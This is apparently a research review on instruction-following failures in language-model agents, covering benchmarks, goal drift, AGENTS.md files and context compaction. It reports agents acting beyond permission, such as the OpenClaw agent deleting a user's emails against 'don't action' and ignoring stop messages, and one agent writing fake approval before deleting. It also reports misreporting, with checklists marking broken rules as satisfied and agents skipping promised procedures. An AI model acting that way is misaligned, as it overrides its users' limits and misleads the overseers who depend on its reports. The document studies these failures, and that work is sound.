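One run on the measles brief shows how hard such failures are to classify. In its first proposal, before any pressure, Flash-Lite set the minimum county population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. It repeated the wrong number in every later checklist and marked the rule as satisfied. When last probed, it gave the correct number, so the run counts as "knows but violates". But it had also answered 1,000 when probed after the second and fourth turns. The model may have sometimes copied the rule from the brief and sometimes from its own earlier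 replies.

The checklists did not help find failures. For the five commercial models, a judge that checked each rule separately found 282 cases in the pressure and reminder conditions where a model stretched or broke a rule. The final checklist covered that rule in up to 229 of these cases and marked it as satisfied in 223 of them. No checklist marked any rule as broken. If the models had knowingly set rules aside, one would expect them to admit it at least a few times, especially since the system prompt told them to refuse changes that would break a rule.

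#### Reminders and corrections

The two reminders in the fourth condition made the model return to the brief after the second and fourth turns. They lowered Qwen's rate from 55% to 36% and Sonnet's, as judged by GPT-5.4, from 99% to 87%. Llama stayed above 90%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25%.

In a smaller experiment, after each turn, a second model named the rules that the proposal was breaking. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, by 26 points. But in the letter-monitoring experiment with older adults, everyone who had been failing began to pass once the experimenters pointed out each mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because the monitoring model could name the wrong rules, and the user kept asking for changes that worked against the rules it should have named.

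### Rules that pile up

Other conversation tests add rules over time without applying pressure. One of these is *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the image-question test in which repeating all the rules at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points. It gave three models new rules between questions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Average per-rule compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Most conversations had six rules by the tenth turn, so the decline reflects both more rules and more text.

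Repeating the rules raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance from 77.1% to 97.4%. The model could evidently satisfy nearly all the rules together, so most of its failures came from not finding or not using rules scattered through the conversation. *OPRD* (2026) proposes training coding agents to get this benefit without reminders. A student model learns to behave like a teacher model that has the reminders in its context.

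Multi-IF, another test from 2024, had only three turns and added a new rule at each of the last two. According to Kutomanov, the compliance of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%, and models increasingly broke rules they had followed in earlier turns. Following a rule once shows that a model understood it, but not that it could still state the rule later.

#### Fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended the conversation to 50 turns. They collected rules from real chats and kept those that suit many topics, that models do not follow by default, and that judge models assess consistently. In 1,400 simulated conversations, a user asks everyday questions while the rules stay in force. The scores measure whether the model follows all the rules in force at each turn. They tested 11 models, most of them open-weight.

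Canaverde and colleagues found that the average loss across models between the first and last turns was 26% with one rule, 38% with three rules given together, and 63% with three rules given one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one rule and up to 25% with three given together. The paper summarises the losses as over 11% for one rule and over 38% for three given together, but these two figures do not seem to describe the same models.

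The larger losses with three rules again need comparing with the independence baseline. Suppose a model follows a single rule in 90% of responses at the start and 64% at the end, a loss of 26 points. If it followed each of three rules independently at those rates, the share of responses that follow all three would fall from 73% to 26%. If the conversation began with one rule and ended with three, compliance would fall from 90% to 26%, a loss of 64 points, which is almost exactly the loss in the test.

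When three rules were added during a conversation, models did worse after the third arrived than they did at the same turn when they had received all three at the start, even though the number of rules was then equal. One possible reason is that the earlier replies, written before the newer rules were given, served as examples of breaking those rules.

In another version, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each change, even 40 turns into the conversation, and then usually fell faster than it had at the start. Models can evidently follow a new rule late in a long conversation, but they seem to have more trouble continuing to follow it. Their earlier replies under the previous rule may add to the difficulty.

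Part of the decline may have occurred because the rule was no longer in the model's context. When a conversation outgrew the context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule. Dropped turns cannot explain the 27% fall in average accuracy in a mixed version of the test, where every current rule was at most 15 turns old. SEQUOR did not test recall, so it cannot show whether the models could have stated the rules they broke.

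Xu and colleagues found no such decline as conversations grew from four to ten turns, and models followed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the latest one. Ten turns may be too few for the effect to appear. The tested models also wrote only the last reply, after GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier ones. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, including any mistakes.

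### Promising a procedure and skipping it

A model sometimes states a rule without being asked, by promising to follow it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared such promises with logs of what the agents did. In one task, the user told the agent to open each file individually with a particular tool and not to use scripts or other agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions, then processed the files in bulk every time. None of the six models tested, which also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instruction in any of 60 sessions. All six are now well behind the best available models.

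Shin measures the gap as the rate of promised compliance minus the rate of actual compliance. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 100 percentage points. Among other kinds of procedure, models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but instructions to mask private information only 4% of the time. Removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance from zero to about 75%.

This looks more like setting the rule aside for an easier method than like goal neglect. The agents had stated the rule, but they broke it every time in a task with little else to remember, and they mostly followed it once the shortcut was gone. Shin blames training that rewards what a model writes without checking what it does. The contrast between audit trails and file reading fits that account, since an audit trail leaves visible text, but the contrast doesn't show how these models were trained.

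Nine people who read only the text of the agent's answers failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which it had complied. For rules about procedure, only the log of tool calls shows whether an agent did what it promised.

### Goal drift

An agent can also deviate from its original objective over time, which *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls goal drift. The paper tests for this in a simulation where an agent manages a fund's investments, one trading quarter per step. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks serve either that goal or the rival goal of profit, so the agent has to choose between them.

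The rival goal enters in two ways. In the pressure setting, emails and news articles argue for it but never order the agent to change course. In the goal-switching setting, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its main goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund has reached a certain size. Arike and colleagues then compare the run with a baseline run that has neither pressure nor a temporary goal:

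drift through action = *φ*(baseline) − *φ*(test)

drift through inaction = *ψ*(test) − *ψ*(baseline)

Here *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal, and *ψ* is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks that served the temporary goal. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in stocks serving the assigned goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift through action is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero, and the maximum is one.

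In the four models, all from 2024, drift through action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful system prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly, but was less effective after the agent had pursued a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

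#### Copying earlier actions

To test whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of random replies. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. The evidence is only suggestive, because an agent that copies random strings cannot call its tools and so counts as drifting, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

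At the end of each run that combined goal switching with pressure, the agent was also asked which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the assigned one, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. An agent showing goal neglect would still name the assigned goal while acting against it. However, the question did not properly test recall, because an agent that says it is now pursuing profit might still be able to quote the system prompt if asked for its original goal.

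#### Newer models and inherited runs

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its drift score at each step is equivalent to the share of the agent's money currently in the wrong stocks plus half the share left uninvested, so an agent that corrects its portfolio can return to zero.

Pressure alone caused little drift in these models, but many of them drifted when they took over a run that GPT-4o mini had started or when their own earlier actions had served the opposite goal.

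| Setting | What was already in the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, 30 steps | System prompt only | All newer models stayed at or near zero |
| Inherited pressure run, next 10 steps | 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal |
| Inherited goal switch, next 10 steps | GPT-4o mini's 16-step temporary phase and 10 further steps | Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently reached zero |
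| Longer inherited goal switch, next 10 steps | The same with a 32-step temporary phase | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero |
| Goal reversal, next 10 steps | 15 steps by the same model towards the opposite goal | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept the old goal |

After an inherited goal switch, most models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old stocks. This resembles goal neglect more closely, because the models had identified the goal but left a required step undone. Unclear wording accounts for some of the failures. GPT-5-mini drifted in inherited pressure runs when the system prompt didn't specify that the budget included stocks already held, and stopped drifting when it did.

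The results also depend on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. It has to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. This task involves simpler decisions and fewer tools. The assigned goal also conflicts with a widely shared moral view, so a departure from it might reflect a model's trained values instead of drift.

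### Competing aims and load

In both goal drift studies, the complexity of the agent's instructions stays about the same while the emails, or the record of earlier actions, push the agent toward another goal. Goal neglect can occur without a rival goal, since the letter-monitoring participants who ignored the plus and minus signs had no reason to prefer the side they were watching.

By this standard, Kruthof's pressure condition belongs with the studies of competing aims, even though the models could restate their rules. For example, a request to add a component to a study conflicts with a limit on the study's budget. Under pressure, the models stretched or broke resource rules in 26% of checks, the highest rate for any type of rule, compared with 4% for prohibitions. But there were only seven resource rules, and the difference between types of rule did not grow significantly under pressure.

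An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving models the same brief with five, ten or 20 compatible rules of similar difficulty and running each version with both neutral and pressing requests. If the models broke the original five rules more often as the list grew, even when the user only wrote "Continue.", and could still state those rules, that would be good evidence of neglect. An increase only with the pressing requests would point to competing aims.

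The cause also affects which remedy is likely to work. Repeating the rules helped when they were scattered through a conversation, but many of the agents that inherited a drifting run could already identify the right goal, so they might benefit more from a context without the earlier actions. Compaction could remove those actions, but it might also remove the rules.

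## The instructions that working agents receive

Developers write an agent's rules to get a job done, and their prompts are longer and less tidy than those in the tests so far, where experimenters wrote or selected most of the rules to suit a measurement. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) built the *AGENTIF* test from the prompts of 50 real agent applications.

### Prompts from 50 applications

Forty of the agents came from public code, including the coding tool Cursor, and ten came from company workflows. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. Qi and colleagues then combined each request with the agent's system prompt. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630. They contain 8,415 rules, an average of 11.9 per prompt.

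Formatting rules govern the structure of the output, such as a table or JSON. Semantic rules govern its content and style, and tool rules govern which tools the agent may call and with what parameters. The prompts also express rules in different ways. A plain rule always applies, a conditional rule applies only in certain circumstances, and some rules are only implied by an example of the desired output.

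A program checks some of the rules, GPT-4o judges others, and some need both. For example, if a rule requires an abstract to have at least 100 words, GPT-4o finds the abstract and a program counts the words. Conditional rules count only when their condition holds.

The table shows the share of rules that four of the 15 models followed, and their joint compliance.

| Kind of rule | o1-mini | GPT-4o | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
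|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 59.8% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Conditional | 37.5% | 35.1% | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Implied by an example | 80.8% | 80.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Formatting | 66.1% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Semantic | 59.1% | 56.5% | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Tool | 43.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| All rules | 59.8% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.9% |
| Every rule in the prompt | 26.9% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 22.2% |

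No model met every rule in more than 27.2% of prompts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

The joint scores are low, but far higher than they would be if failures to follow each rule were independent. In that case, a model that followed each of 12 rules 60% of the time would follow all 12 in about 0.2% of prompts. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts. The joint scores are higher partly because some prompts have few rules and many conditional rules never apply.

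Scores generally fell as prompts got longer or contained more rules, and above 6,000 words almost no response met every rule. But the longest prompts come from different applications than the shorter ones and contain different rules, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of load.

### Conditions and tools

One conditional rule that Qi and colleagues give as an example requires the output to include the keyword "paper" if it exceeds 100 words. Whether this rule applies isn't settled when the model starts writing, so the model has to track the length and include the keyword once the text passes 100 words. An unconditional rule to include "paper" wouldn't require this tracking. The changelog rule has the same structure, since the agent has to make the change before it can check whether a customer would notice it.

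Qi and colleagues tested how often models broke conditional rules because they misjudged the condition. They took the rules that four models had broken and removed the conditions, so that the rules always applied. If a model then complied, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition the first time. This accounted for more than 30% of the failures, although some models may just have done better on a second attempt. In the other cases, the model still broke the rule.

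Scoring errors may also have lowered the results for conditional rules. For many of these rules, a language model decides whether the condition holds. If it wrongly decides that the condition does, the tested model can lose a point for correctly ignoring the rule.

Tool descriptions are difficult partly because they are detailed, and the details of one tool may be spread over several parts of the prompt. Qi and colleagues examined 50 tool errors from each of the four models. The main errors were calling a forbidden tool and failing to call a required one. Wrong tool names and parameters were less common. Reasoning models skipped required tools more often, possibly because they relied on their internal knowledge.

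About a quarter of the prompts also have rules about other rules, such as an instruction to follow only one of several. Models generally did worst on these. A model that follows the wrong rule may have misread which one applies, and that is not goal neglect.

### Conversations written by experts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 expert-written conversations, each with up to 20 criteria for the final reply. It includes only conversations in which a model had already failed, so the test is harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion, and a reply passes only if it meets all of them.

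GPT-5 passed 77.9% on average across three categories, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 74.7%. GPT-5 passed 86.9% when the instructions were given in a single message, 73.9% when they carried over from earlier turns, and 72.8% when they came from the system prompt.

The system-prompt conversations also had the most criteria, averaging 9.8, compared with 6.1 for carried-over instructions and 7.4 for single messages. If GPT-5 met each criterion independently, its scores would correspond to about 97% per criterion for system prompts, 95% for carried-over instructions and 98% for single messages. By this rough estimate, individual instructions were hardest to follow when they carried over from earlier turns.

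### Coding agents with about 30 rules

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models in working coding agents. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 217 tasks, with an average of 33 checks per task. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of the checks but passed every check in only 28.1% of tasks. The other models passed every check in between 10% and 18% of tasks.

Ding and colleagues also told four of the models which checks they had failed and asked them to try again. Joint compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, to between 35% and 46%. The models could evidently follow some of the rules they had broken, though a second attempt without feedback might also have raised compliance.

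*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. It spread the rules across the system prompt, tool descriptions, project files, user messages and skills, which are reusable guides to particular kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules it was scored on, GPT-5.5 followed 83.1%, and the weakest model followed 72.1%.

A model may satisfy a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. To identify such rules, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with the rule left out and, where that evidence was missing, relied on existing labels. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed its usual behaviour than it did overall.

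The exact scores are uncertain. A program alone decided only 13% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues changed the judge model for a small sample, the new judge agreed with the original on 62% of verdicts. Since every task had roughly the same number of rules, the benchmark can't show whether more rules lead to more failures.

### How instruction files grow

Developers keep adding instructions to files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed 67% of the Claude Code files it studied in more than one commit. Each addition may make sense at the time, but later developers may not know whether they can safely remove it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that 74% of the directives in one collection of agent rules gave no reason.

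dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined the files of 100 popular open-source projects. Anthropic's documentation recommends fewer than 200 lines, but 42 of the files were longer, with the longest running to 1,477 lines. Another 24 files had never changed since their creation, even though work on the projects had continued.

dos Santos and colleagues used a language model to look for contradictions and then checked its findings by hand. They confirmed contradictions in 16 files. One file told the agent to put new components in the folder `packages/ui/components`, then gave `packages/components` in its step-by-step instructions. An agent can't follow both, so breaking one of them is not neglect.

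When rules conflict, which one the agent follows may depend on where each appears. In 32 tasks with a deliberate contradiction, Ding and colleagues found that all eight models usually followed the system prompt or the user over the project's documentation. Huang and colleagues tested nine models on four pairs of conflicting rules and found that the models gave project files the same priority as system prompts and user messages, and higher priority than tool and skill descriptions. Both tests are too small to establish a general order of priority.

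### What the files change

Several studies in 2026 compared coding agents with and without instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of those with full results here. It tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of software repairs, using files that a language model had generated. It also tested them on 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects, with no file, a generated file or the developers' own file.

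Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites the study as showing that the files generally reduce success. Generated files did raise costs by 20% to 23%.

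The agents did follow many of the instructions. When an instruction file mentioned the Python tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher costs. An instruction file can therefore change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds.

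A smaller study by Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, points the same way. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Some runs had no instruction file, some had the full file in the prompt, and some had guidance that the agent could open when needed. Claude passed 53% to 56% of runs and Codex 53% to 59%, with no significant difference between conditions. But Khatri estimates that a study of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

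One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task. The average was 2.4 with the file in its prompt and 1.7 when Claude could open the guidance itself. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it is based on few tasks.

Findings on efficiency are also mixed. Khatri reports that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found shorter running times and fewer output tokens with instruction files, but Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

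#### Compliance and file length

McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* measured compliance with one rule across 1,650 coding sessions. The configuration file required the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Agents never wrote this comment without the rule, so any compliance came from the file.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with the rule in 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% of functions when the file had 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, respectively. Moving the rule within the file made no detectable difference. Adding a second file that banned comments inside functions had no detectable effect either, and compliance stayed at about 64%.

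Compliance depended much more on the task than on the length of the file. It was above 80% in two tasks that usually needed only one function, 71% when the agent built a large dashboard, and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. If longer files gave the agent more instructions to handle, these results fit poorly with the 2008 account of human neglect, in which the total complexity of the instructions matters most. But McMillan tested only one simple rule, and varied the length of the file, not the number of rules the agent had to act on.

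### Shrinking Claude Code's system prompt

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The company found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic had found conflicting instructions in records of its staff's sessions. A single request could contain instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments, because they came from different sources: the system prompt, skills and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think more to do so.

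Some of the old rules were also wrong in certain cases. The earlier system prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line, although complex code sometimes needs more. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that resembles the surrounding code, including in how many comments it has. Anthropic had accepted the stricter rule because older models often wrote poor comments without it.

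The result may mean that newer models need fewer rules. If a model already writes sensible comments, a rule about them adds little. This is plausible because Huang and colleagues found that models do better on rules that match their usual behaviour, and such rules may be unnecessary.

The other reading is that the evaluations did not measure compliance with the removed rules. Anthropic doesn't describe the evaluations, but coding tests generally check whether the code works, and a badly placed comment doesn't break it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents could change their behaviour considerably with little change in their success rate. Anthropic could distinguish the two readings by running the same tasks with the old and new prompts and scoring compliance with each removed rule that it still wanted Claude to follow.

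Both readings may be partly right, but neither shows how many rules a model can follow, since a model that works well with few rules may also be able to follow many. Finding that limit requires adding rules until compliance drops, as IFScale does with lists of required words and Kutomanov does with a word-replacement task. The 80% also refers to the length of the prompt, and some of the deleted text repeated other instructions or was moved elsewhere.

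### Loading instructions when needed

Anthropic moved some of Claude Code's guidance, including its instructions for code review, into skills that the agent opens when it needs them. Claude also now has to search for the full descriptions of some tools before using them. These changes leave room for more tools and keep irrelevant instructions out of the context. Anthropic recommends that users likewise split their own instructions into smaller files.

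The agent then has to recognise when it needs a file. This turns a plain rule into a conditional one, and if the agent doesn't open the file, the rule never enters its context. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents working without a reminder opened the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs. Dang and colleagues found that agents open rule files far more often when someone has put the rules in a local file.

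Agents may open the file and still not follow the policy in it. Some policies required agents to refuse to contribute, but no agent did so unaided. When the prompt quoted the prohibition, three of the four agents still never refused, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, refused in at most 10% of runs. The quoted rule was already in the context, so loading it earlier could not have helped. The agents may have put the user's request for a contribution ahead of the policy.

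When an instruction file refers to another document, a short note about when to open it might help. dos Santos and colleagues found 14 instruction files that referred to other documents without explaining what those documents were for. One practitioner they cite warns that Claude often ignores a bare file path and needs to be told when and why to read the document.

### Turning rules into checks

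Thoughtworks' *Agent instruction bloat* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy's technology guide, advises teams to convert as many instructions as possible into automatic checks, then test the rest with each new model and delete any it no longer needs. Thoughtworks cites Anthropic's shorter prompt and says that the newest models follow instructions more reliably. Anthropic instead says that the models have better judgment and can manage without many of the instructions.

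Programs can detect rule violations that are visible in the code or in the record of the agent's actions. Linters, which scan code for style problems and likely errors, can check line length, naming and import order. Formatters can correct spacing without involving the agent. A hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point, can block a commit if the tests haven't run.

Dos Santos and colleagues examined 100 files and found that 58 contained the kind of rules that such tools normally enforce. Deleting those rules saves space, but if the project doesn't run the tools, the agent loses its only instruction on what those rules covered.

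In the delivery-date example, a program could check the line length, detect new libraries and changes to the database files, and confirm that the tests ran. The changelog rule is harder to check because a program can tell whether the agent added a line to the changelog, but not whether a customer would notice the change. If the hook required a line for every commit, the agent would have to add entries for changes that no customer could see. A judge model could assess each change, but it might make the same mistake as the agent.

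A check also means the agent doesn't have to recognise when a rule applies. When a hook blocks a commit with a message that gives the reason, the rule is back in the context just when the agent has to act on it. Some breaches can't be undone, so the check has to run before the action. A pre-commit hook can catch a missing changelog line in time, but it runs too late to stop a command that deletes the database.

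## The deleted emails and the summaries that lose rules

In February 2026, an agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and no check of this kind stopped it. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through a chat app. She had asked it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

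Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running one command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and ended the processes.

### Yue's explanation

Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. The mention of a "keep list" in the agent's comments fits this explanation, because it shows that the agent still had some results of its sorting when it was no longer waiting for approval. But the screenshot shows commands and messages, not the summary the agent was working from, so it doesn't establish that the rule was missing.

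According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have led the agent to act even with her rule still in its context.

The agent's own account doesn't show whether it still had the rule when it deleted the emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes Yue as writing "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve" and asking whether the agent remembered. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's message restated the rule, so a model that had lost it could have agreed just as easily.

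The ignored stop messages are a separate failure, to which the model may not have contributed. PC Gamer reports that OpenClaw apparently aborts its work when it receives the single word "stop", but all of Yue's messages were longer. In a test version dated the day after her post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort. Other messages go to the model, though not always immediately. OpenClaw used to hold new messages by default until the current run ended, but now passes them on before the model's next step. If Yue's copy worked the older way, the model may not have received her messages in time.

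### How compaction works

After each step, the software that runs an agent compares the length of the context with a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. When the context reaches the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session so far. It then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

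Some agents also carry over the latest messages unchanged. OpenClaw does this and keeps the full history on disk, according to its documentation page *Compaction*, but the model no longer has the older messages in its context.

When the new context fills up, the process repeats, and the next summary draws on the previous one. If one summary omits a rule, later ones will too unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. A lapse while writing a summary therefore affects everything that follows, whereas an ordinary lapse can be temporary. In the padded-context pilot, the model often left out the answer line on one attempt at a problem and included it on the other.

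Whether a rule survives therefore depends partly on where the user put it. A rule in the system prompt or in a file that the software reloads comes back each time. Yue had given her rule only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file would have survived. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software reminds the agent to save important notes there before compaction, but the agent still has to recognise that a rule is worth saving.

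### The inbox experiment

Yue's account prompted a controlled version of the incident. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, first published in August 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They told it to suggest which emails to delete but to delete nothing until it was given approval. The delete tool itself did not require approval. Compaction began at 100,000 tokens and used OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

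Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to compaction, then continued from each summary five times, with a different message each time, such as "Keep going." or "Continue." None of the messages authorised a deletion. In another condition, the first message after compaction also restated the rule.

| Stage or condition | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
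| After compaction | 100 | 30 |
| After compaction, rule restated | 100 | 13 |

The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%).

These sessions are not independent, because five continuations share each summary. The 25 sessions with the rule come from only five summaries, and the other 75 come from 15. The zero deletions before compaction come from only 20 different sessions, so the true deletion rate could be as high as about 14%. The agent was also further along in its work after compaction. A control group that read the whole inbox without compaction would have separated the effect of compaction from the effect of being further along, but the inbox was too long for the model's context window.

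In 47 of the 75 sessions that lost the rule, the agent still deleted nothing, perhaps because the user had only asked for suggestions. But a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails. Such a change could help explain why, in 13 sessions, the agent still deleted emails after the user restated the rule.

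In those 13 sessions, the newest user message contained the rule when the agent resumed work. One agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. This second agent evidently still had the rule available in some form, which makes it the closest case to goal neglect in the experiment. Restating the rule helped but did not fully solve the problem, as with Mittal's reminders in single prompts.

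### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues then tested rule loss more widely with a set of tests called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three sources: agents using tools, agents doing research on the web, and conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 judged whether each history's summary still stated the rule. In a check of 50 summaries, its verdicts all matched a human annotator's.

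The table shows the share of rules that each summary method kept. GPT-5.4-mini, which has a larger context window, summarised histories of about 220,000 tokens, while the other models summarised histories of about 100,000.

| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
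| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%. That figure includes two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly every rule. The average for the six rows in the table is about 23%, and for GPT-5.4-mini alone it is 50%. Because the results range from 0% to 98%, readers can't infer much about a particular agent from any average.

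The conversations were probably the hardest because each one consisted of about 128 separate chats joined together. A rule from the first chat may have looked irrelevant by the end, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session".

#### Length, position and wording

Summaries of shorter histories kept more rules. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. The summaries barely grew with the history. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so it had to cover ten times as much material in about the same space.

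Summaries also kept fewer early rules than late ones. With the same model and prompt, and 100,000 tokens of tool use, the summary kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Halving the history raised these shares to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues explain this by the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that request but hardly moves a late one. The summarizing model seems to have the same difficulty with distant rules as the model in the padded-context pilot.

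Users can make rules somewhat more likely to survive summarization. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 9% to 22% when gpt-oss-120b summarized the tool-use histories with Anthropic's prompt. Repeating a rule up to about ten times also helped, but the benefit had levelled off by 30 repetitions. Changing the summary prompt to ask for every lasting rule raised retention on the conversations from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

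#### What the model did afterwards

To see how much the losses affected behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a set of tools and a request that tested one of six rules. For example, a user who had told the agent to only draft emails, not send them, would ask it to email Sarah. The model followed the rule in 27.8% of scorable cases when it had never received it, and in 99.7% when the rule came directly after the summary.

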